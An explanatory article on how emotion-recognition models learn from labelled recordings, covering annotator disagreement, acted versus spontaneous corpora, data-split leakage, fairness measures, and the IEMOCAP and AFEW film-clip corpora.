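# Demographic and scenario bias in emotion-recognition training data

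## How emotion-recognition models learn from labelled recordings

Emotion recognition is the use of software to assign an emotion to a person from a recording, usually of the face, the voice or both. Developers intend it for uses such as driver monitoring, online teaching, health care and call centres. Nearly all current systems are machine-learning models, which learn from examples rather than from written rules for what an emotion such as anger looks or sounds like. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to a collection of recordings, which researchers call a corpus.

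A model's behaviour depends heavily on who appears in the corpus and what they were doing. Several well-known corpora come from narrow sources: ten actors in a studio (IEMOCAP), characters in films (the EmotiW challenge) and children on a YouTube channel (EmoReact). A model can score well on such material and still fail in a classroom, and finding out whether the pupils' age or the classroom setting is responsible takes some care.

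### From recording to prediction

Researchers usually begin by cutting the recordings into short clips, often one utterance each. Annotators then watch or listen to the clips and label them. IEMOCAP's annotators chose from ten options, including neutral, frustrated, excited and "other", according to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025).

Annotators often disagree. Suppose five people judge a clip, and one votes for neutral, two for angry and two for sad. No emotion has a majority, and researchers commonly drop such clips, which leaves a corpus with clearer cases than those in everyday life. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 35 speech corpora, keeps the votes where a corpus includes them. It would label this clip 0.2 neutral, 0.4 angry, 0.4 sad and 0 happy.

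The model receives each clip as an array of numbers (pixel values, or measurements of the sound) and computes a probability for every emotion on the list. Training compares these probabilities with the clip's label. A common measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the labelled emotion. If the model gives an angry clip a 0.9 probability of anger, the error is about 0.1; if it gives 0.1, the error is 2.3. Over many passes through the corpus, training adjusts the model's internal parameters in small steps that lower the average error. The model can learn to use any cue that lowers the error, including one that only happens to accompany the emotion in these recordings. Researchers then run the model on clips they held back from training and compare its outputs with the labels.

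### What a label records

Categorical labels name an emotion, most often one of the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise) or neutral. Dimensional labels place the emotion on numerical scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which some researchers call activation, from calm to excited. Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* that anger and excitement both have high arousal but differ in valence.

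An emotion label usually records what observers perceived rather than what the person felt. In acted corpora, it often records what the actor was trying to express. Of the 28 acted speech corpora that Zhang and colleagues list, 24 are labelled only with this intended emotion, while all seven of their corpora from outside the laboratory are labelled with observers' judgements. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the expression that a face displays from the person's underlying state.

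Two statistics show how far apart these things can be. For categories, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each call 80% of clips neutral and 20% angry, they would be expected to agree on 68% of clips by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Actual agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outside annotators' labels for written texts with the writers' own labels and found kappas between 0.15 and 0.6, depending on the emotion.

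For valence and arousal the usual score is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). With *x* for the predictions and *y* for the labels, it is

CCC = 2 · cov(*x*, *y*) / (var(*x*) + var(*y*) + (mean(*x*) − mean(*y*))²)

A concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 1 means perfect agreement between predictions and labels, and 0 means none. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC is lower when predictions track the labels but are consistently too high or too low. If the labels are −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and a model outputs 0, 0.5 and 1, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.57.

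*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares felt with perceived emotion in MuSE, a corpus of spoken monologues whose speakers rated their own state after each one. Agreement between speakers and outside observers, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), was 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal. A speech model trained on observers' labels from podcasts scored 0.48 against the MuSE observers' arousal ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Speakers gave one rating for a monologue of about two minutes, while observers rated segments of about twelve seconds. This difference could explain part of the mismatch, but averaging the observers' ratings over the whole monologue did not bring them closer to the speakers' ratings on arousal. Valence was easier to predict when speakers talked about something personally important.

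Self-reports can also be wrong, because people exaggerate, play down or misremember what they felt. A high test score is therefore evidence that a model reproduces the judgements of a particular set of annotators, who do not always agree. Georgiou and colleagues report that in AffectNet, a large corpus of face photographs from the web, two annotators chose the same category for only 60.7% of the images they both judged.

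### Posed, acted, induced and spontaneous expression

Corpora differ in how their expressions were produced. Some contain posed expressions, which people make on request and without a story. JAFFE, a face corpus from the 1990s, contains 213 photographs of ten Japanese women making seven requested faces. Others contain acted expressions, which people perform as part of a role. In RAVDESS, 24 actors speak the same scripted lines with different emotions, so only the delivery changes. Actors can also improvise, using their own words in a given situation. The 200 professional actors in the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) recorded separate scripted and improvised sessions.

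Induced expressions come from people who are reacting to a stimulus presented by researchers, not performing. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) describes one such dataset, MuSE, in which 28 college students spoke in response to emotional material, in stressed and unstressed conditions. Spontaneous expressions are neither performed for the recording nor deliberately provoked. The standard speech example is MSP-Podcast, which takes its clips from existing podcasts, although podcast hosts presumably know they have an audience.

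These categories have no sharp boundaries, and researchers sometimes classify the same corpus differently. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) describes the eNTERFACE'05 corpus as induced reactions to scripted scenarios, while Zhang and colleagues classify it as acted speech. The phrase "in the wild" is even more confusing. It means only that the material comes from outside the laboratory, so it covers film clips even though every expression in them is a performance.

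There is reason to think the difference between acted and spontaneous expression matters for a model. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked each of 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with facial movements that were even moderately reliable and specific. Observers' judgements also shifted when they could read the scenario. A review of more than 1,000 published findings by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reached a similar view of the research as a whole. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, typical study designs miss the variety with which people convey emotion in real life.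 A corpus of requested faces excludes most of that variety from training. Yet acted material remains the norm in speech research. Four of the six popular corpora that *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) examined are acted, and researchers often use them for applications that involve spontaneous speech.

### Who was recorded, and in what situation

A skewed corpus can mislead a model. In an invented example, a corpus contains 1,000 photographs of faces, 200 of them labelled surprise. The photographer asked for surprise with a dropped jaw and for every other emotion with closed lips. The rule "open mouth means surprise" therefore fits all 1,000 labels. It also gives a perfect score on held-back photographs from the same session, so that test cannot reveal that the rule fails elsewhere. A model that has learned the rule then labels 100 video frames of people in conversation. In forty frames the person's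 mouth is open, nearly always because they are speaking, and in five of those forty the person is surprised. The model labels all forty as surprise and is wrong about thirty-five.

In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) found that five expression-recognition models, all trained mostly on data from adults, tended to misclassify children's open-mouthed faces as surprised.

In the invented corpus, people posed and nobody spoke. This is scenario bias, a skew in the situations recorded, such as a studio, a film scene or a reaction to a video. Demographic bias is a skew in who appears in a corpus, by age, gender or ethnicity. The term also covers the unequal errors between groups that may result, but these are a separate matter. A skewed corpus does not always produce them, and they can occur even with a balanced one. Scenario bias alone can also produce unequal errors between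 groups. If children in some setting hold their mouths open more often than adults do, the open-mouth rule will be wrong about them more often, and adding closed-mouthed children to the corpus would not fix this.

When two corpora differ in both the people recorded and the recording scenario, comparing them cannot show which difference caused a gap in accuracy. Suppose a model trained on adult actors in a studio gets 80% of clips right for new adult actors and 50% for children at home who are reacting to videos. The 30-point drop could come from the children's faces and voices, the living-room light, the lack of acting, or some mixture. Testing the model on adults reacting to the same videos at home would help separate these causes. If it scored 55% on those adults, most of the drop would be due to the situation, whereas a score of 75% would mean that most of it was due to age. Testing it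 on children acting in the studio as well would show whether age lowers accuracy by the same amount in both places.

Researchers who reuse existing corpora seldom have all four cells. Hallmen and colleagues say that their tests on child datasets do not separate an effect of age from the effects of recording conditions. Speech research has the same difficulty with more variables. Zhang and colleagues transfer models between four English corpora that differ simultaneously in recording conditions, the number of emotions listed, and whether the labels describe intended or perceived emotion.

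Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can substantially reduce accuracy even when the two corpora look alike. AffectNet and RAF-DB both consist of face photographs taken outside the laboratory. In figures collected by Georgiou and colleagues, a model called S2D classified 92.2% of RAF-DB test images correctly after training on RAF-DB, but 76.2% after training on AffectNet.

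### Scores, and which people are in the test

Accuracy is the share of clips for which the model's output matches the label. It overstates performance when one emotion dominates. With 90 neutral clips and 10 angry ones, a model that always outputs "neutral" has an accuracy of 90%. Recall is the share of clips with a given label that the model classifies correctly. Here it is 100% for neutral and 0% for anger, so the average over the two classes is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing. Speech researchers call this average unweighted average recall, or UAR.

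Any score also depends on how researchers divide the corpus. In a speaker-independent split, nobody appears in both the training and the test part. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) took seven model configurations from five published papers and ran each on three acted speech corpora, once with a random split that put the same actors in both parts and once with a speaker-independent split. Accuracy was lower with the speaker-independent split in every case, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The largest drop was on a corpus with only four speakers, where a model fell from 88% to 25%. Guessing among seven emotions would give 14%. On a corpus with 107 speakers, the one model tested still lost 31 points.

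Every actor in the three main corpora performs every emotion, so an actor's identity alone does not reveal the label. A model can, however, learn how a particular actor sounds when angry. Familiar voices are probably only part of the explanation. Several of the original papers added copies of their clips with shifted pitch or added noise before splitting the corpus, so altered copies of training clips ended up in the test set. A model trained without such copies, built on a speech network pretrained on other audio, lost between 7 and 26 points.

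A speaker-independent split gives only limited evidence of how a model will perform outside the dataset, because the test speakers were recorded in the same studio, followed the same instructions and often belong to the same demographic groups as the training speakers.

### When a high average hides a group

Scores for the whole test set can also hide unequal errors between groups. Two fairness measures address this, and *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao, 2021) applies both to emotion recognition.

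Statistical parity requires the model to output "angry" equally often for every group, regardless of how the clips are labelled: Pr(output angry | group) = Pr(output angry). Equality of opportunity applies only to clips labelled angry and requires the model to output "angry" for the same share of them in every group: Pr(output angry | labelled angry, group) = Pr(output angry | labelled angry).

Here is an invented test set with 900 clips from group A and 100 from group B.

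| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labelled angry | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Model outputs "angry" | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Outputs "angry" and is correct | 171 | 8 | 179 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 76% | 95.8% |
| Share of clips with output "angry" | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of angry clips found | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |

The overall accuracy of 95.8% looks excellent because group A supplies nine-tenths of the clips. Statistical parity holds, since the model labels 20% of the clips in each group "angry". Equality of opportunity fails by 55 points, because the model finds 95% of the angry clips in group A but only 40% in group B. The model also wrongly labels 12 of the 80 other clips in group B "angry" (15%), compared with 9 of 720 in group A (1.25%), and neither measure shows this difference separately.

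Equality of opportunity can also hold when statistical parity fails. If 40 of group B's clips carried the label angry and the model made no errors, it would mark 40% of group B's clips as angry but only 20% of the other group's. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that a model cannot in general satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

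For an anger detector, equality of opportunity is usually more informative than statistical parity, but it relies on the annotators' labels being correct. If annotators see anger more readily in the faces of group B, a model that reproduces their labels perfectly will still satisfy equality of opportunity. Checking statistical parity would reveal the difference in outputs, but not whether it came from the annotators, the situations in which group B was recorded, or a real difference in how often people were angry.

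## Ten actors in a studio: IEMOCAP from 2008

IEMOCAP, the Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture database, contains about twelve hours of English dialogue that ten actors performed in pairs at the University of Southern California. Motion-capture cameras tracked small markers on the actors' faces and hands. Researchers still test new models on the corpus in 2026, so many published results depend on how those ten people spoke and on the few scenes they performed.

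### Why the designers hired actors

When the USC group planned the corpus, people in most emotional recordings simulated a requested emotion, often in a single sentence. Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) objected in *IEMOCAP* that isolated sentences leave out the conversation, which affects how people express and perceive emotions. Most existing corpora also contained only sound, and many had few speakers. Models trained on these corpora did much worse in real applications, where emotions blend. The group's own previous corpus consisted of one actress reading neutral sentences in several emotions.

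Other teams had instead collected real-life recordings from television programmes, call centres and an airport's lost-luggage desk. Busso and colleagues pointed out that copyright and privacy rules prevent researchers from sharing much of this material, and that researchers cannot control where the microphones and cameras stand, what people say, which emotions occur or how noisy the background is. Skilled actors can consent to wide distribution, wear markers and repeat a scene. The group argued that giving them a role, a partner and a situation to respond to would produce more natural emotions than having them read sentences.

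The practical half of this argument is strong, and it helps explain why so many laboratories could use IEMOCAP. The claim about naturalness had less support. Busso and colleagues conceded that their corpus was only "semi-natural" by the field's classification, since actors may exaggerate. They planned to have people judge how natural the recordings seemed, but had not done so when they published.

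### Three plays and eight situations

Five women and five men took part, seven of them professional actors and three of them final-year drama students. Each of the five recording sessions paired one woman with one man.

For the scripted part, the researchers read more than a hundred ten-minute plays and chose three, each with one female and one male role. The actors memorised their lines and rehearsed under an experienced director, who tried to prevent exaggeration. For the improvised part, they used their own words in eight situations, each with a target emotion for each actor. In one, a traveller is furious because an airline has lost a bag worth over $150 and offers $50 for it, while the airline's employee stays neutral. In others, a friend has died of cancer, or someone announces an engagement.

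The motion-capture equipment limited how the actors could behave. One actor at a time wore 53 markers on the face and eight more on a headband, the wrists and the hands. Eight cameras stood about a metre from that actor. Both actors sat, about three metres apart, so that the partner stayed out of the cameras' view. The researchers asked them to gesture naturally but not to cover their faces. The pair then repeated the whole performance with the markers on the other actor. The actors said they felt comfortable, but the recordings give a video model examples only of seated adults, half of them with markers on their faces.

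The researchers cut the dialogues into 10,039 speaker turns with an average length of 4.5 seconds. Six USC students labelled the emotions, three per turn. They watched the turns in order, with sound, so they knew what had just happened in the scene. Most models receive one turn at a time. Jaiswal (2023), in *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development*, points out that annotators of corpora such as IEMOCAP therefore have information that the models lack.

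The plays and situations targeted happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state. Annotators could also choose excitement, fear, disgust, surprise or "other". Excitement was common, but fear and disgust each make up less than 1% of the turns with a majority label, and surprise 1% to 2%. Most researchers leave these rare emotions out. *SCoPE* (2026), which presents a method for recognising emotion in conversations, uses the six remaining categories and describes this as the most common choice. A model trained on only these six categories cannot label a turn as fearful.

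### Scripted and improvised turns

USC's *The Interactive Emotional Dyadic Motion Capture (IEMOCAP) Database*, the corpus's official web page, describes the whole collection as acted. Busso and colleagues call the improvised sessions "spontaneous", which has caused some confusion. Schmitz and colleagues, for instance, mistakenly refer to a "non-acted part" of the corpus.

The two kinds of acting nevertheless produced quite different material, as Busso and Narayanan, in *Scripted dialogs versus improvisation*, found when they compared them.

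| | Scripted | Improvised |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5,255 | 4,784 |
| Different words used | 1,489 | 2,864 |
| Turns with a disfluency | 30% | 44% |
| Overlapping speech | under 5% | about 15% |
| Turns with a majority label | 66.9% | 83.1% |
| Agreement between annotators (kappa) | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Anger, as a share of turns with a majority label | 23% | 7% |

The improvised part is smaller but has almost twice the vocabulary, because all five pairs spoke the same lines in the plays. Disfluencies include fillers such as "um", repeated words, and phrases such as "I mean". Busso and Narayanan counted them with a simple automatic search, so the percentages are approximate. The same search found disfluencies in 43% of turns in Switchboard and 54% in Fisher, two corpora of telephone conversations. In this respect, the improvised turns resemble real conversation more than the scripted ones do.

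The kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, which extends the measure to more than two annotators. Values of 0.20 for the scripted sessions and 0.34 for the improvised ones are both low. The scripted value is lower because a play moves its characters from one emotion to another over ten minutes, while each improvised situation gives an actor one emotion to convey. In the many turns that fall between emotions, one annotator may still hear frustration when another already hears anger. The annotators also rated the scripted emotions as less intense, with average valence and arousal closer to the middle of the scales. Busso and Narayanan suggest that actors who concentrate on remembering lines may neglect the emotion.

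The IEMOCAP paper also reports that the upper and middle face moved more during improvisation, and treats this as further evidence of stronger emotion. The paper's averages do not support the reported difference, because movement is slightly greater in the scripted turns for six of the seven facial regions.

Annotators agreed more on the improvised part than on the plays, perhaps just because an actor with a single assigned emotion is easy to read. Busso and Narayanan did not conclude that the improvised part better represents real life. Improvisation has the pauses, interruptions and word choice of natural speech, but the emotions in the plays shift and blur, which may be closer to what people express from day to day. Deciding between them would take experiments in which people judge naturalness, and the researchers had not run any.

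Researchers have still often preferred IEMOCAP's improvised half, whose labels are clearer. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021), which is mainly about calls to an emergency centre, used only the improvised turns, citing the higher agreement among annotators. Researchers who use both halves usually drop turns without a majority label, which removes a third of the scripted turns and a sixth of the improvised ones.

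Testing on improvised rather than scripted turns raises scores considerably. Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) collected published results on IEMOCAP in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*. One model had an average recall of 76.4% on improvised turns and 63.9% on scripted ones, and another had 79.3% and 70.4%. The same model will look about ten points better in a paper that reports only the improvised figure than in one that reports only the scripted figure.

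Scripted speech can make recognition harder or easier, depending on the corpus. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* paper cites a 2017 study by Neumann and Vu in which models trained on IEMOCAP's improvised turns did better than models trained on scripted or mixed turns. In the Thai corpus, accuracy was higher after training on scripted sessions (74.0%) than after training on improvised ones (61.8%). The Thai actors repeated fixed sentences, whereas IEMOCAP's actors performed whole scenes, so "scripted" means something different in each corpus.

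The table's last row shows that anger is about three times as common in the scripted turns as in the improvised ones. A model could therefore lower its training error by treating fluent, rehearsed delivery as a sign of anger, which would be a subtler form of scenario bias. When Jaiswal trained models on IEMOCAP and penalised them for keeping information that distinguishes scripted from improvised turns, six of eight scores on two other corpora rose by 2 to 4 points.

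### What the actors thought they had expressed

Six of the ten actors also labelled their own improvised turns. Busso and colleagues compared these labels with the annotators' majority label, leaving out turns without one. The actors matched the majority label 60% of the time on average, with individual actors ranging from 44% to 79%. The annotators matched it 79% of the time.

The annotators' figure was bound to be higher because their own votes decided the majority label. If two annotators choose "angry" and one chooses "frustrated", the label becomes "angry" and two of the three match it automatically. When everyone gives one label per turn, the annotators as a group always score at least 67%, while an actor, whose vote did not count, could score zero. The 19-point difference therefore exaggerates how much the actors disagreed with outsiders about their own turns.

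Some real difference between the actors' and annotators' labels probably remains. In follow-up work, Busso and Narayanan compared the two groups more fairly by calculating agreement with and without each rater, and kappa fell when they included the actors' own labels. The actors knew which emotion each situation was supposed to produce and how they usually convey it, and they applied labels more selectively. Some of them would often have named a different emotion from the one IEMOCAP assigned.

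### The same plays in training and test

IEMOCAP has no official division into training and test data, and how researchers divide it affects the scores. Antoniou and colleagues' survey includes four models with published results for both a random and a speaker-independent split. Their accuracy was 6.5 to 6.9 points lower on the speaker-independent split. Baah-Mensah and Owusu found drops of at least that size on other acted corpora.

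To keep speakers apart, researchers usually train on four sessions and test on the fifth. The plays still appear in both parts. The leak works like this:

1. All five pairs perform the same three plays, and each pair performs them twice. A given line can therefore occur up to ten times in the corpus.
2. A researcher holds back session 5 for testing. The line still occurs up to eight times in the training data, spoken by the other four pairs.
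3. Suppose the line is "You never listened to a word I said" (an invented example) and the annotators usually labelled it angry. A model that receives the transcript learns to connect these words with anger.
4. In the test, the actors of session 5 say the same words. The model can output "angry" because it remembers the line, without having learned anything about how people express anger in words it has not seen.

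The memory can be wrong, since actors can deliver a line differently and annotators can hear it differently. But it gives the model help it would not have in any real conversation.

Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion Approaches for Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Acoustic and Text-Based Features*, measured the effect by splitting the corpus in three ways. One split was random. Another kept each session's two speakers together, as most papers do. The strictest also separated the plays, using only the third for testing and the other two for training. On each split, they tested models that received only the transcript and a model that received only acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness. Every model classified speech as happy, sad, angry or neutral.

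They plotted the results as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the four emotions. For anger, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen angry turn a higher anger score than a randomly chosen turn with another label. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. The random split gave clearly inflated scores for both the text and acoustic models, while the split by speaker did so only for the text models. Separating the plays leaves less training data, which could itself lower scores, but the acoustic model's score hardly fell. The drop in the text models' scores is therefore mostly due to the repeated lines.

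With speakers and plays both separated, the results were as follows.

| Model input | Average AUC | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.782 | 56.0% |
| Text, with GloVe | 0.736 | 47.8% |
| Text, with BERT | 0.792 | 55.2% |
| Sound and text (BERT), trained together from the start | 0.857 | 65.1% |

GloVe represents a word the same way wherever it occurs, while BERT, a language model, takes the rest of the sentence into account. Earlier papers had found that text models clearly outperformed acoustic ones on IEMOCAP, but under the strict split, the better text model was only about as good as the acoustic one. The leak could also mislead a researcher choosing between models, because the best size for the BERT-based model depended on how the data were split. Adding text to sound still raised average recall by nine points.

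The finding that sound is hardly affected may not extend to newer speech models. Pepino and colleagues used measurements that carry little information about words, whereas many current systems start from networks that can recognise speech. In *Extending RNN-T-based speech recognition systems with emotion and language classification*, Kons, Aronowitz and colleagues (2022) trained a speech-recognition system to write an emotion label after its transcript. Because phrases recur between sessions, the system could have learned emotions from the text alone. To rule this out, they ran the experiment separately on scripted and improvised turns. Accuracy was 71.5% on scripted turns and 73.1% on improvised ones, and they concluded that the system used relevant features of the sound.

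It very likely did, since accuracy on the full corpus fell from 72.0% to 58.2% when they kept the acoustic part of the network fixed. But similar scores on the two halves do not rule out memorised lines, because scripted turns are usually harder and repetition could have made up the difference. After training on IEMOCAP, the system's word error rate fell from 19.9% to 15.4% on the scripted turns but only from 28.1% to 27.1% on the improvised ones, as one would expect if it had learned the plays.

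### Current practice

Recent proposals for a common standard separate training and test data by speaker but not by play. Antoniou and colleagues recommend a ten-round test that leaves out one speaker each time. They use 5,531 turns (55% of the corpus) labelled neutral, sad, angry, happy or excited, and merge the last two labels. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* cites an earlier finding that about 81% of papers using IEMOCAP report results that others cannot reproduce, and proposes a fixed rotation of the five sessions. Both proposals would make papers easier to compare, but text models would still be trained and tested on the same plays.

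The same is true of much work from the past two years. *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2026), which examines how much preceding dialogue a model needs, trains on sessions 2 to 4, tests on session 5, and calls this the standard split. *GatedxLSTM* (2025), whose model uses both transcripts and sound, assigns whole dialogues at random to training, validation and test to prevent leakage. This keeps neighbouring turns in the same set, but with 151 dialogues, five pairs of actors and three plays, random assignment will almost certainly put the same actors and plays in both the training and test sets.

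Even researchers who look for leaks can miss this one. In *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) test models that predict whether the next turn will bring a different emotion, using IEMOCAP and three other corpora. They compared the full text of dialogues and removed 134 test dialogues from the DailyDialog corpus because exact copies were in the training data. A check for exact copies misses two performances of the same play if they differ by even one word, such as an added "oh".

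Researchers can avoid the problem by separating the plays, as Pepino and colleagues did, or by leaving them out. Leaving them out discards half the corpus, though, and models score higher on the half that remains.

### One woman and one man in the test

IEMOCAP is balanced by gender, with five women and five men. Schmitz and colleagues used it to study whether emotion-recognition models treat women and men equally, comparing models that received sound, text, video or a combination. After removing rare emotions and turns without a majority label, they had 7,380 turns in five categories: frustrated, neutral, angry, sad and happy (which included excited). They trained the models on sessions 1 to 4. From session 5, they used even-numbered turns to choose the best version of each model and odd-numbered turns to test it.

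They scored the models with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of a model's "angry" outputs that are correct). The last column below gives the average difference in F1 between the genders.

| Model input | Accuracy | F1 | Gender gap in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 28.6% | 27.0% | 1.36 |
| Text | 65.3% | 65.2% | 1.01 |
| Video | 23.0% | 13.1% | 4.63 |
| Sound and text | 65.8% | 65.6% | 1.86 |
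| Sound, text and video | 65.2% | 65.4% | 2.14 |

Schmitz and colleagues concluded that text was the most accurate single input and the least biased, and that adding video was hard to justify. They suggested that text was less biased because it contains the fewest clues to a speaker's gender.

The video result is weak evidence because the model was right only 23% of the time. Guessing among the five categories would be right 20% of the time, and always answering "frustrated", the most common label, would be right for about 25% of turns in the filtered corpus. A gap between the genders in such a model may reflect only which labels it tends to output and how often each of the two test speakers received them. Schmitz and colleagues warn that the models without text had learned poorly and that this may account for part of the apparent bias. The text model's 65% probably comes partly from remembered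 lines, since its training data contain the plays that the session 5 actors perform.

A larger gap appeared in anger detection, where every model that received text scored roughly 10 points of F1 lower for women than for men. Schmitz and colleagues thought it unlikely to be a fluke because it appeared in all of these models, but they could not say what caused it. The consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these models used the same text features and were tested on the same 740 or so turns from one woman and one man, the actors in session 5. If the woman played anger quietly, or the man's angry lines happened to contain more obvious words, every model would show the gap.

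Testing on all five sessions in turn would help, but ten speakers are still very few. Suppose that a model's recall for anger varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that there is no true difference between the genders. The gap between the average of five women and the average of five men then has a standard deviation of

√(10²/5 + 10²/5) ≈ 6.3 points.

About a third of the time, the choice of actors alone would produce a gap larger than that in either direction. With one woman and one man, the figure rises to 14 points. Recording more turns from the same actors would measure each of them more precisely but would not reduce this variation, which depends on the number of actors. On the same assumptions, a study would need about 63 speakers of each gender for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. For comparison, the MSP-Podcast test set that Pepino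 and colleagues used has 50 speakers, none of whom appear in its training data.

In the scripted plays, actresses play all the female roles and actors all the male roles. A gender gap in these turns could therefore come from the speakers or from the lines written for them, and recording more pairs in the same three plays would not separate the two. The improvised situations allow a better comparison because the woman and the man swapped roles when the motion-capture markers moved from one to the other.

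## Film clips: AFEW and the EmotiW challenge from 2011

Acted Facial Expressions in the Wild (AFEW) is a corpus of short clips from feature films, each labelled with one of seven emotion categories. Abhinav Dhall and three colleagues first described it in 2011. From 2013 to 2019 it was used in a yearly competition, Emotion Recognition in the Wild (EmotiW), in which research teams ran their models on clips whose labels the organisers kept secret. AFEW has hundreds of performers, compared with ten in IEMOCAP, and they move around in many indoor and outdoor settings. But they are still acting, and film crews chose the lighting, camera angles and music.

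### Why researchers turned to films

Most collections of facial expressions at the time were recorded in laboratories, with plain backgrounds, steady light and little head movement. Researchers wanted spontaneous expressions from everyday places, but *Emotion Recognition In The Wild Challenge 2013* (Dhall, Goecke and colleagues, 2013) described collecting them as tedious and noted that the existing spontaneous corpora also came from laboratories. Films already contained difficult conditions such as dim rooms, cluttered backgrounds, turned heads and background noise, and using them meant that nobody had to film strangers in their private lives.

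Dhall and colleagues conceded that film sets are somewhat controlled and did not claim that AFEW was spontaneous. They argued that good actors try to mimic real behaviour, so their performances come closer to it than laboratory recordings do. In *BAUM-2*, Eroglu Erdem, Turan and Aydin (2014) similarly considered their own corpus of film and television clips more natural than other acted corpora, because screen actors perform within a story.

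The argument is convincing for light, noise and head movement, but weaker for facial expressions. Some actors recall a personal experience to feel the emotion they are playing. Krumhuber et al. (2020) point out in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* that even these actors display the emotion with the deliberate intent to communicate it. People in daily life often have no such intent, and sometimes try to hide what they feel.

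Later writers often blurred the distinction between acted and spontaneous expressions. The 2013 paper lists AFEW as partly "spontaneous" in a table comparing corpora, and a widely used survey, *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018), describes AFEW's film clips as containing spontaneous expressions. A reader relying on the survey could easily take a good AFEW score as evidence that a model works on people who are not acting.

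### From subtitles to labelled clips

Subtitles for deaf viewers describe sounds and behaviour as well as speech, with notes such as [CRIES] or [SHOUTS]. In *Collecting Large, Richly Annotated Facial-Expression Databases from Movies*, Dhall, Goecke and colleagues (2012) used these notes to find emotional moments without watching whole films. A program searched the subtitles for emotion-related keywords and played the film for as long as each matching subtitle stayed on screen. A labeller then chose the emotion and recorded the actor's name, gender, age and head position. Actors' ages came mostly from the film database IMDb, while the labeller usually guessed the character's age by eye.

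The seven categories are Ekman's six basic emotions plus neutral. Clips last between 0.3 and 5.4 seconds. The corpus grew over the years, so figures from one version do not apply to the next.

| Version | Clips in the challenge | Training / validation / test | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFEW 3.0 (2013) | 1,088 | 380 / 396 / 312 | 75 films |
| AFEW 6.0 (2016) | 1,749 | 773 / 383 / 593 | Films, with reality television in the test set |
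| AFEW 7.0 (2017) | 1,809 | 773 / 383 / 653 | As in 2016, with a sitcom added to the test set |

AFEW 3.0 had 1,832 clips, but the organisers used only those showing a single person. *AffectNet* (2017) describes an earlier version that came from 54 films and showed 330 people aged 1 to 77. Eroglu Erdem and colleagues give the upper age as 70.

For the 2013 challenge, the organisers published a profile of the performers. The three parts together contain 315 people, 181 male (57%) and 134 female. Ages run from 8 to 76, and the average in each part is between 33 and 37. The profile does not include ethnicity, and the labelling scheme had no field for it.

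No actor or film appears in more than one part. This is stricter than the usual split of IEMOCAP, which separates the actors but not the plays.

Two related corpora reuse the clips. Static Facial Expressions in the Wild (SFEW) consists of still frames. Dhall, Goecke and colleagues report in *Static Facial Expressions In The Wild* that its first version had 700 images of 95 people. A later version was used for a separate EmotiW task in 2015. AFEW-VA, from 2017, has valence and arousal ratings for every frame of 600 clips.

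The search method affects which emotions enter the corpus. Subtitle writers note a sob or a shout because deaf viewers would otherwise miss it. A silently frightened character makes no sound to describe, so the search tends to miss the scene unless the dialogue contains a keyword. AFEW therefore probably overrepresents loud, obvious emotions, even compared with films in general.

### EmotiW results from 2013 to 2019

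Winning accuracy rose every year. *Investigation of Multimodal Features, Classifiers and Fusion Methods for Emotion Recognition* (2018) lists the results up to 2017. The 2018 figure comes from the provisional ranking in *EmotiW 2018* (Dhall, Kaur and colleagues, 2018), and the 2019 figure from *Information Fusion in Attention Networks Using Adaptive and Multi-level Factorized Bilinear Pooling* (2021).

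| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.0% | 50.4% | 53.8% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 61.9% | 62.8% |

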